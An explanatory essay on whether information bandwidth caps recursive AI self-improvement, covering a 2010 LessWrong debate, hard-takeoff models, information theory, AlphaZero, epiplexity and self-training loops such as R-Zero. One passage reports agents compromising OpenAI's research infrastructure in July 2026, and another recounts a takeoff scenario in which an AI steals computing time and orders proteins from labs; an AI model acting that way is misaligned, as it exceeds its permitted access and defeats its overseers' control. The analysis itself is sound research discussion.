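# Is an AI's rate of self-improvement limited by information bandwidth?

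## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems continue the work. One thing that could limit the speed of this process is how quickly the AI gets information. A system learns which changes make it better by testing them against something outside itself. If the results arrive slowly, improvement may be slow too, however quickly the system thinks.

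A short 2010 exchange on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, covers most of the disagreement over this question. It began with a post by an AI researcher using the name rwallace. *The Curve of Capability* argued that each doubling of resources tends to produce about the same gain in capability, whether in chess programs, rockets or brains. Computers already help to design the next computers, rwallace said, and this results in only steady exponential growth. A commenter, JGWeissman, thought this was a weak test, because the bottleneck in chip design lies outside the part that improves. rwallace answered that there will always be such a bottleneck, if only "because the ultimate source of information is feedback from the real world".

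JGWeissman replied that an AI could surpass people long before it met that limit, because people do not observe "anywhere near as fast as physically possible" and do not draw every conclusion their data would support. An AI could therefore improve on people in two ways. It could gather more information per day with better instruments and more experiments. It could also reason better, which would raise its sample efficiency (how much a learner improves per unit of data) without requiring new observations.

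rwallace did not accept that the data limit lay somewhere up ahead. On this view people are already up against it: anyone who could get the same performance from less data and more computation would be doing so. The data requirement falls as computers and algorithms improve, but it has a floor, and rwallace expected the fall itself to follow the same slow curve as everything else. The weak point here is the assumption that people have already found the cheap substitutions. A better researcher might find ones that they missed, and whether an AI would do so is the very thing in dispute. Another commenter, Perplexed, also noted that the "curve" looks like the economists' diminishing returns, which is a rough observation with many examples and some exceptions.

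I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave an early argument for expecting AI to improve itself quickly. He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

A hard takeoff is a stronger idea than an intelligence explosion because it also specifies the speed. AI rises from roughly human level to far superhuman in a period too short for society to respond, such as days to months. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketches a scenario in which the AI avoids waiting for a new chip factory by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on more machines. It still has to wait at one point, when it emails DNA sequences to laboratories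 that make proteins to order, because the fastest of them take seventy-two hours. When AI-made software improvements drive accelerating progress on a roughly fixed stock of hardware, the process is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

### Four things that go by the name of bandwidth

In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked the Extropy email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Sandberg had just attended a workshop where some people expected self-improvement to outrun society's ability to adapt and others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. Sandberg suggested seven limiting factors: the economic growth rate, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware demands relative to available hardware, bandwidth, and lightspeed lags. In *Why an Intelligence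 Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) went through the list and argued that none of the seven was likely to prevent an explosion.

Sandberg listed bandwidth separately from the gathering of empirical information. The distinction is useful because people use "bandwidth" for at least four different flows of information.

The input rwallace had in mind is anything that reaches the learner from the outside world, such as text, measurements and experimental results. The learner's information bandwidth is the rate of this input in bits per second. Training feedback is the part of this input that consists of scores and corrections showing how the system's own attempts went. Feedback can be scarce even where data are plentiful. For example, a model may work on a program for an hour and receive only a pass or fail result.

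Traffic between AI systems matters when many copies share a project and have to wait for one another's results. Loosemore and Goertzel call this inter-AGI bandwidth (AGI being artificial general intelligence) and distinguish it from intra-AGI bandwidth, the traffic between the parts of a single system. The internal traffic engineers worry about most is memory bandwidth, the rate in bytes per second at which a processor can move data to and from its memory. It governs how fast a model runs but has no direct effect on what the model learns. Reading the same stored model a thousand times moves a lot of data but adds no information about the world. Faster memory also doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for a crystal to grow or a patient to recover.

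### Bits, training and computing power

A bit is the information gained from learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. In the game of twenty questions, a player who always splits the remaining candidates in half gains one bit per answer, and twenty answers pick out one object from 2^20, or 1,048,576. With a million candidates left, asking "Is it the Eiffel Tower?" will almost certainly bring a no, which rules out one candidate and gives about 1.4 millionths of a bit. A yes would give about twenty bits. An outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more information. Storage size is a different measure, since an hour of video of a blank wall can fill gigabytes and carry almost no information.

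Pretraining teaches a model to predict each next token (a word or word fragment) in a large body of text. The text supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to grade the predictions. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it according to a score. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The score often comes from a verifier, which is a program, test or judge that checks whether an answer is correct. The model generates its own training material in RL, and the new signal from outside comes mainly from the scoring.

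A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers measure a training run by the number of FLOP it takes, and a chip by how many it performs per second. A method's algorithmic efficiency is how much capability it yields from a given amount of computing power. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave investors an example in a video that Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of computing power to train, a fourfold "compute multiplier" reduces that to 25, or lets the company use the same 100 units to train a model that would once have needed 400.

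### One cycle of improvement in late 2026

AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" in a narrower sense than the one above. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. As of mid-2026, the company had not built such a system. The laboratories do have a cycle in which people and AI systems share the work.

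Anthropic runs a small-scale test of self-improvement with every model it releases. It gives the model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as it can while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude needs very little outside information for this, chiefly the running time and the test results. So low-bandwidth feedback can support large gains, at least where the goal is fixed and a machine can measure it. Anthropic warns, though, that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it does not represent a speedup of real training.

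The full cycle begins when somebody proposes a change, such as a new training method, a new source of data or a faster piece of code. Anthropic's staff, working with AI, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Choosing among them is harder, and people still do most of it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers there set the priorities and judge which results to follow up, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what their AI agents write. Sample efficiency could limit progress at this step, since a researcher who learns more from past results wastes fewer trials.

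The next step is the experiment. Writing the code for it has become easy. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026. Running the experiment requires chips, and OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Memory bandwidth can also limit this step, because it helps determine how fast the agents themselves run. Communication between systems can be a limit too, because many agents working at once have results to exchange. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for each human workday.

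Someone or something then has to score the result. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that the evaluator, the mechanism that decides what counts as better, is the bottleneck in every branch of the field. Self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot. Both the rate of useful feedback and its reliability limit self-improvement at this step.

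Changes that score well go into a large training run. The most obvious inputs to this step are data and FLOP, but it can also reveal a shortage of information that was not apparent in small experiments. In one Anthropic project, Claude-powered agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If that is common, researchers will be able to learn some facts about large models only by training them, which is slow and expensive.

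Finally, the company deploys the new model, both to customers and to its own researchers, who use it to start the next round. Deployment brings in information that no laboratory has, and greater intelligence cannot make some of it arrive faster. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use.

The word "closed" has two meanings in accounts of this cycle, which are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. For questions about information, a loop is closed when the system learns only from its own output, with no new outside signal. An agent that works unattended against a test suite is in a closed loop by the first definition but not the second, because the test results come from outside the model.

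Speeding up one step of the cycle doesn't speed up the others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall effect. If the part of a job that takes a fraction *f* of the time runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If automation eliminated the time spent on a part that takes 90% of the total, the whole job would run only ten times faster. This kind of limit has already appeared at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the code. In 2010, rwallace used the same law to explain why clever algorithms seldom change the curve of capability, since even an infinite speedup on 5% of a problem gains only about 5% overall. In that thread, JoshuaZ gave the factoring of large numbers as a counterexample. There the algorithm is the entire problem, and new methods made it possible to factor a famous challenge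 number within a few years, rather than the centuries forecast from hardware progress alone.

### A total, a rate and a delay

"Information limits self-improvement" can mean three different things. The first is a cap on total improvement that extra time does not raise. For example, a system that can study only a fixed archive will eventually extract everything in it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes a claim of this type about software and chips, predicting that progress in both will eventually plateau and may slow long before then. A cap does not determine how fast a system improves before reaching it, so a hard takeoff can still happen if the cap is far above human level.

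The argument between rwallace and JGWeissman was about a cap on the rate. A learner that receives at most *B* bits per second has received at most *B* × *t* bits after *t* seconds. The total can grow for ever, but its growth cannot keep accelerating unless the system widens the channel. Without a wider channel, faster improvement has to come from getting more out of each bit. Whether the cap matters depends on how high it is, which has to be measured.

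A temporary delay postpones self-improvement but doesn't set a lasting limit on its rate. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. A graph of that month shows a sharp drop in RL training, but the drop is not evidence of a lasting limit.

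Waits that recur in every cycle are harder to classify. They lengthen the generation time, which is the time between one improved system and the next one it helps to make. If every cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, a fixed wait still permits exponential growth. It rules out growth that approaches infinity at a finite date, which according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. But a hard takeoff does not require infinite growth, and one commenter in the 2010 thread said the idea was only ever a speed that leaves humans no hope of keeping up. Thirty three-day cycles fit into ninety days, and thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion. If each cycle needs a six-week training run, only two fit into the same period.

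## Whether a system can learn more than it takes in

The limit on the rate of learning that rwallace had in mind is a theorem when stated strictly. A learner that receives at most *C* bits per second for *T* seconds gains, on average, at most *C* × *T* bits about anything it did not already know.

The proof uses mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y*), which is how many bits knowing one thing tells you, on average, about another. If *X* is a coin toss and *Y* is a truthful report of it, I(*X*; *Y*) is one bit. If the report is right only half the time, it is zero. Now let *X* be a fact about the world, *K* everything the learner has at the start, and *D* everything that reaches it in *T* seconds. The channel can deliver at most 2^(*CT*) different messages in that time, so *D* holds at most *CT* bits, and it cannot reveal more about *X* than it holds:

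I(*X*; *D* | *K*) ≤ *C* × *T*

The bar means "given", so the left side is the information about *X* that *D* adds to *K*.

Asking better questions helps a system learn faster, but only up to the bound. A perfect player of twenty questions averages one bit per answer, and a poor player averages less. This is a serious argument against a hard takeoff if self-improvement depends on facts about the world that arrive at a fixed rate. A system a thousand times more intelligent than a person would waste fewer of the incoming bits, but once it wasted none, more intelligence would not make it improve faster.

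### When nothing comes in

In a closed loop, *C* is zero. Suppose a model with parameters θ₀ writes its own training text, and training on that text produces a model with parameters θ₁. Chance enters when the model samples its words, but the random numbers have no connection with *X*. The new parameters therefore depend on *X* only through the old ones. Statisticians write this as a chain, *X* → θ₀ → θ₁, and a theorem called the data processing inequality holds for every such chain:

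I(*X*; θ₁) ≤ I(*X*; θ₀)

To prove it, add up what the two models together reveal about *X*, starting once with the old model and once with the new one. The totals must agree:

I(*X*; θ₀) + I(*X*; θ₁ | θ₀) = I(*X*; θ₁) + I(*X*; θ₀ | θ₁)

The second term on the left is the information about *X* that the new model adds to what the old one already contains. It is zero because the new model comes from the old one and noise unrelated to *X*. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(*X*; θ₁) is at most I(*X*; θ₀). The same argument applies to each later round, so self-training can lose information about *X* but cannot add any, no matter how many rounds are run.

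All of this assumes that no signal about *X* enters from outside. A model that doesn't know a safe's four-digit code can print all 10,000 possible codes, but nothing in the list shows which one is right. Trying a code on the safe provides some of that information, as does having someone who knows the code cross out some of the wrong ones. The assumption therefore fails when people select among a model's outputs, even if the model wrote every word. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, list sensor readings, failed experiments and proof checkers as other outside corrections a loop can receive. They also point out that a large body of real data may correct a model very little if the model already represents what is in it.

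An outside signal can correct a model even when it is a small part of what the model learns from. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each round mixes some of a fixed outside distribution into the model's own. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, both the share and the model's original error shrink towards zero, with one per cent of the error left after 99 rounds. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error never goes away. The error shrinks to zero only if the running total of the outside shares grows without limit.

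Mutual information is an average over possible outcomes, so it is awkward to apply to a fixed object such as a file. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a second program turns file *x* into file *y*, then joining it to the shortest program for *x* gives a program that prints *y*. The complexity of *y* therefore exceeds that of *x* by at most the length of the second program, plus a small constant. A billion digits of pi take up more than 400 megabytes, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

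This measure ignores running time. Two programs of equal length have the same complexity, even if one finishes in a second and the other would run for billions of years. Shannon's measure of information, in bits, also ignores running time, and the bandwidth argument overlooks this.

### The case of AlphaZero

In Go, two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The game involves no chance or hidden information, so the rules alone determine which positions are winning. A short program could find them by labelling every finished game with its result and then working backwards, giving each position the best result that the player to move can force. This method, called minimax, would take impossibly long because the work grows exponentially with the size of the board. But the rules leave no uncertainty, in Shannon's sense, about perfect play, so a system that has them needs only computation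 to work it out, not more information.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, shows how much a system can learn from computation alone. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how probable each possible move is and who will win. A search then explores sequences of moves from that position, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions so far. AlphaZero picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, and also to predict the actual winner. The improved network then guides the next search.

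AlphaZero began with random play. DeepMind (2018) reported that it passed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi program Elmo after two. In Go it took thirty hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. These times were short because the system ran on so much hardware. According to the news site VentureBeat, training took at least 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion in all, on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips and 16 of the second generation. Four hours of work on 5,000 chips would take a single chip more than two years.

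Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where the information in such a system comes from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains almost no information, because a short program run for long enough would reproduce it. This is correct, but the measure ignores how long the program takes to run, which matters to anyone with limited computing time.

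Whether AlphaZero's training is a closed loop depends on what counts as the learner. The network alone receives information from outside, because a separate program applies the rules and reports each result. A win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Zenil and colleagues do not regard self-play as closed, for the similar reason that the rules and the winning condition stay the same however the network changes. But the system as a whole contains the rules and received no new information about the game after the start, so its information bandwidth was zero. It still went from random moves to superhuman play. The data processing inequality holds either way, but it sets no useful limit on a system that already has the rules.

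Games are an unusually favourable case, however, because the rules provide a perfect verifier that takes almost no compute to run, and the goal never changes. Zenil and colleagues note that in broader self-improvement the evaluator may itself have to improve, and no set of rules exists for that. Having all the information also doesn't guarantee progress. In an experiment in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model training on its own answers to mathematics problems reached its best accuracy in round 4 of 15 and then declined, even though the correct answers follow from the problems.

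### Epiplexity

If Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures both miss what AlphaZero learned, a measure that captures it would be useful. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

The definition starts from a message in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second is the actual data, in a code that uses few bits for whatever the program considers likely. A longer program can capture more patterns, which shortens the second part. Only programs that run within a time limit *T* may compete, and the winner is the program *P* with the smallest total:

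|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of additional bits needed to encode the data *X* with that program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that minimizes the total. The additional bits used with that program are the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to a learner with that much time.

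A long series of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict the tosses better than guessing. A strictly alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either. A cryptographic random-number generator might stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. By Shannon's measure the output holds only 256 bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that to any learner limited to a feasible (polynomial) running time, it looks like almost a million bits of noise with hardly any structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

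A deterministic program can therefore increase the amount of information that a limited observer faces, but in this example it only adds noise. The theory gives weaker support for the idea that a program can create structure. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. For a billion bits of data, this gives a lower bound on the order of thirty bits, far too little to account for a chess network. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

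One can estimate epiplexity from a neural network's loss curve during training. The loss is the number of bits the network needs to encode the next piece of data before learning from it, and it falls as the network learns. The estimate is the area under the curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, it averages 1 bit per token above its final value, so the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the loss stays flat, and small for very simple data, because the loss drops at once.

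This method is crude, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a student network learns from data generated by a teacher network, and the gap between the networks at each step determines how many bits are needed to describe the student. The area method's estimate is usually several times larger. Both methods rank datasets fairly similarly by how much structure they have, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

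### Experiments with cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight possible combinations of these three values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. For each of three rules, they measured a dataset of 100 million tokens.

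| Rule | What the loss does in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly and levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three programs are equally short and did the same amount of computation. Rule 15 produced simple repetition, rule 30 produced output the networks could not distinguish from noise, and rule 54 produced patterns the networks took a long time to learn. Computation can therefore create learnable structure, but more computation does not guarantee it. The choice of generator matters a great deal for AI companies that generate synthetic training data.

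In another experiment, the network had to learn a skill that the generating program did not have. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The generator only had to apply the rule, but the network had to work out which hidden values were consistent with the part of the result it had seen. Its loss settled at the number of hidden bits, which was the lowest loss possible. The computation it needed grew exponentially with that number, as one would expect if it was testing every combination. Its epiplexity grew too. This is evidence against the common idea that a model can never know how to do more than the source of its data. Similarly, a reader who wants to predict the murderer in a crime novel has to solve a case that the novelist, who may have chosen the murderer before planting the clues, never had to solve.

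More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted the final row of 64 steps of rule 54 directly with one that predicted sixteen stages along the way. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more of the recurring patterns and how they interact. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because this network had learned the rule itself and could apply it. Epiplexity is therefore a poor measure of ability. For example, the short minimax program would play Go perfectly if it had unlimited time, but AlphaZero needs its millions of parameters because it has to move within seconds.

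The same work shows why raw bits per second are a poor guide to how fast a system can learn. In a dataset of small images, over 99% of the information was random to the networks, mostly the exact brightness of pixels, yet this random information still counts towards *C* × *T*. The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. The second is harder because the model has to work out how the game reached that position. With more compute, this format gave higher epiplexity, and the model trained on it was significantly better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

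A fixed dataset still has a ceiling. From published measurements of how loss falls with more data, Finzi and colleagues derive the epiplexity that *D* tokens would yield with unlimited computing power, as long as the measured trends continue:

β/(1 − β) × *D*₀^β × *D*^(1 − β)

The constants *D*₀ and β describe how quickly extra data reduce the loss. For text, β is about 0.285, so doubling the text raises the ceiling by about 64%. Extra computation moves a learner towards this ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires more data.

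### Access and total

Zenil and colleagues instead describe computation as creating no information about the outside world but changing how much of the existing information a learner can get at. Their example amounts to a row of 1,024 boxes with a prize in one of them. The full row contains 10 bits about where the prize is. A learner with time to open only half the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average. Half the time it finds the prize and gains all 10 bits, and half the time it gains 1 bit by learning only that the prize is in the other half. With more time, the learner can gain more on average, but never more than 10 bits.

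They define accessible information as the most that any procedure can learn from the data, within a given budget, about the unknown mechanism behind them. It never falls as the budget grows, and it never exceeds the total the data contain about that mechanism. This is compatible with the claim by Finzi and colleagues that computation can create information, because they measure a different quantity. Their epiplexity is the length of the best program within the budget for predicting the data, and this program can be longer than the one that produced the data. On both accounts, a system can get much better without new data if it has not yet worked out what its old data imply.

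Zenil and colleagues tested this on 48 binary sequences from a collection of 11,250 short generating programs. Each method was given the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. One method searched the collection for programs that matched those 16 bits and averaged their predictions. It was right 74.8% of the time once its search budget was large enough to include long enough programs. A small transformer trained on the same 16 bits was right 54.4% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison favors the search method, because its list of candidates included the right answer, and such a list is itself information about how the sequences arose. Still, the test shows that a larger search budget improved predictions while the observations stayed the same. It also shows a limit to that improvement, because the researchers had chosen ambiguous sequences, and no amount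 of computation can decide between two programs that fit the evidence equally well.

A second experiment added evidence one bit at a time. Three versions of the system started with the same 8 bits and went through 14 cycles. The version that accepted its own predictions as evidence ended with an accuracy of 53.8%, about where it began. The version that received a true bit from a random position in each cycle reached 99.0% and identified the exact program in 87.5% of cases. The third version requested the bit it was most uncertain about and identified every program. It needed 5.0 cycles on average, compared with 7.3 for random positions. All three remained perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so checking consistency could not have revealed that the first version wasn't improving.

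In these toy sequences, a few bits from outside the system did what no number of self-generated bits could, as the theory predicts. Better questions also reduced the number of cycles by about 30% without increasing bandwidth, which supports JGWeissman's point that an AI could surpass people by learning more from each observation.

### Does the need for data prevent an explosion?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns the need for data into an argument against an intelligence explosion. It begins with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

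d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

*I* is intelligence, *O* is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate approaches a constant, and the formula produces no explosion.

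Benthall then tries to establish how recalcitrance behaves for prediction, arguing that nothing can be very intelligent without predicting well. An ideal predictor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different hypotheses, and updates it as data come in. Such a system could make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior without data, because the prior is by definition whatever the system did not learn from data. Data have no such ceiling, but the system has to interact with the world to collect them, so it cannot improve this factor entirely by itself. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone will not produce an explosion and that public concern should turn to data access and storage, but concedes that the argument is not decisive.

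The weak step in Benthall's argument is inferring slow improvement from the existence of a ceiling. Calculations cannot be better than perfect, but that limit does not determine how fast a system improves below it, and a hard takeoff only has to cover the range just above human level. A nuclear explosion is fast even though it eventually levels off. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play by calculating better from the same rules, so all its progress falls under Benthall's headings of accuracy and speed. The constant growth rate in the second version of the formula could also be fast or slow, depending on quantities that Benthall does not estimate.

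Benthall has better grounds for doubting that recalcitrance is constant. The easy improvements tend to come first, and the difficulty of getting data depends on the environment as much as on the system. But a system that needs data does not necessarily need people to supply them. Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from isolation, since an AI scientist could read instruments, run experiments and submit its conjectures to independent tests with very little human help. Its pace would then depend partly on how long those experiments take.

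### What a system can compute and what it must measure

Whether incoming information limits an AI therefore depends on what it is trying to find out. Some answers follow from what it already has, such as the best move in a Go position, the factors of a large number, or whether a proof follows from its axioms. The *C* × *T* bound does not delay these. Other answers require new observations, however long the system thinks, such as the code to the safe, the genome of a species that nobody has sequenced, or what a particular customer wants. For these the bound applies in full.

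A single physical system can contain targets of both kinds. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, are chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues had a language model predict the state after a time in which errors grow by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. Even someone who knew the equations perfectly would need to measure the starting state with about 43 more bits of precision than they wanted in the prediction. The model predicted no better with the starting state than without it. But it learned the butterfly-shaped pattern of states that the system visits in the long run, which follows from the equations alone.

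Many quantities of practical interest can be computed in principle but not in practice. Known physics determines how a large molecule behaves, but an exact simulation may need more computation than is available, which makes a laboratory test more practical. A better algorithm or a faster computer can make the simulation more practical instead. A self-improving system can therefore reduce its need for measurements this way, but only for facts that its existing knowledge already determines.

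Much of AI research can be done by computation, without new information from outside. Apart from small hardware effects, the result of a training run follows from the code, the data and the random numbers, all of which the laboratory has before the run begins. When Anthropic found that its agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, that result was, in Shannon's sense, already implicit in its own files, but it had not yet done the computation needed to work it out. Whether a new model's advice helps a patient does not follow from those files, and finding out requires observing patients.

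## What happens when models train on their own output

Language models that train on their own answers are a harder case than AlphaZero, because usually no set of rules determines which answers are right. Many still improve for a few rounds, but then they stop improving and tend to get worse if training continues.

### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, is a useful example because it takes in almost nothing from outside. One model, the questioner, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers them. Wang and colleagues describe the steps of a round.

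The questioner writes a batch of mathematics problems from a fixed prompt, and the solver answers each one several times (eight times in their experiments). Nobody supplies the right answers, so the method takes the most common answer as the label. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the label, the questioner earns a reward of

1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do, so the questioner learns to write problems that are hard for the current solver but still solvable. With this reward alone, the questioner can start writing near-copies of one problem, so the method subtracts a penalty for repetition.

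The updated questioner writes a new pool of problems. The training program removes those on which the solver's answers agree with each other too much or too little, and the solver answers the rest again. Each answer scores 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The next round begins with the two updated models.

The only outside information here entered before the first round, mainly as pretraining text. By the data processing inequality, the loop cannot add information about the right answers, but it can make the solver better at giving them. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and each attempt has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of nine independent attempts is then right about 73% of the time, so training towards the majority answer helps. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority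 is right about 27% of the time, and the same training reinforces the wrong answer. R-Zero also steers the questioner towards problems on which the solver's attempts disagree, where a majority vote is least reliable.

Models can still improve by training on their own output. Wang and colleagues tested R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with about four billion parameters, and the model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 48.9%. The eight-billion-parameter version improved from 49.3% to 54.7%.

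Other loops use some outside information. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes and solves programming tasks, and a Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answer. SPICE draws its problems from a large collection of documents. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the questioner a few human examples and mixes human problems in with the generated ones. Absolute Zero averaged 46.5% on the same mathematics benchmarks, below R-Zero, so a reliable checker did not guarantee a better result. The comparison is imperfect because Absolute Zero practises on code.

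### Fifteen rounds

Wang and colleagues tested how long such gains last by running six loops on the four-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds each. Two of the loops were R-Zero and Absolute Zero. The third was STaR, which in its original form trains a model on reasoning that reached the correct answer. The fourth was SPIN, which trains a model to tell its own responses from human ones, and the fifth was R-Diverse, which penalises repetitive data. The sixth was a plain loop with no special selection or rewards.

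| Loop | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy at round 15 | Accuracy with the stopping rule (round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) |
| STaR | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% | 44.9% (6) |
| SPIN | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% | 46.6% (6) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% | 47.2% (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% | 47.9% (8) |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% | 48.4% (7) |

The paper describes the plain loop inconsistently. Its main text presents the run that peaked in round 4 as R-Zero, but its appendices list R-Zero separately and describe the plain loop as comparing answers with the correct ones. If the appendices are right, the loop that declined most had correct labels, so bad labels cannot be the whole explanation.

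In the plain loop, the model lost solutions that it used to find, which suggests another cause. At several points in training, it tried 500 held-out problems eight times each. The share of problems it solved at least once fell from 75.4% in round 4 to 55.6% in round 15, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model training on what it is already likely to write. Their models generate text at a "temperature" of 0.7, a setting that favours the likelier words. If a model has three ways to begin a solution, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, this setting changes them to about 69%, 26% and 5%. If the model learned to copy those samples exactly, then sampled and copied again, the probabilities would be about 79%, 19% and 2%. This raises accuracy while the most likely method is usually the right one.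 But some problems may be solvable only by the third method, which the model soon hardly ever tries.

The researchers wanted a warning that comes before accuracy falls. After each round they train a very small language model on that round's problems and answers, and then test how well it predicts the text of the next round. Their measure, "learnable information gain", is

*C*ₜ = *L*(*D*ₜ) − *L*(*D*ₜ₋₁)

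Here *D*ₜ is the text from round *t*, and *L* is the average number of bits per token that the small model needs to encode a text after training on round *t* − 1. If it needs 2.0 bits per token for the old text and 2.3 for the new, the gain *C*ₜ is 0.3. If the two rounds contain the same mix of text, the gain is zero. When the small model fits the old round perfectly, *C*ₜ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds (the extra bits needed to encode the new text with a code designed for the old) plus the change in entropy.

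Although the measure is called "learnable", it would, like entropy, give a high score to random characters, which would teach the solver nothing. It also takes only the previous round into account, so a loop that alternated between two fixed sets of problems could keep scoring above zero on average while adding no new problems.

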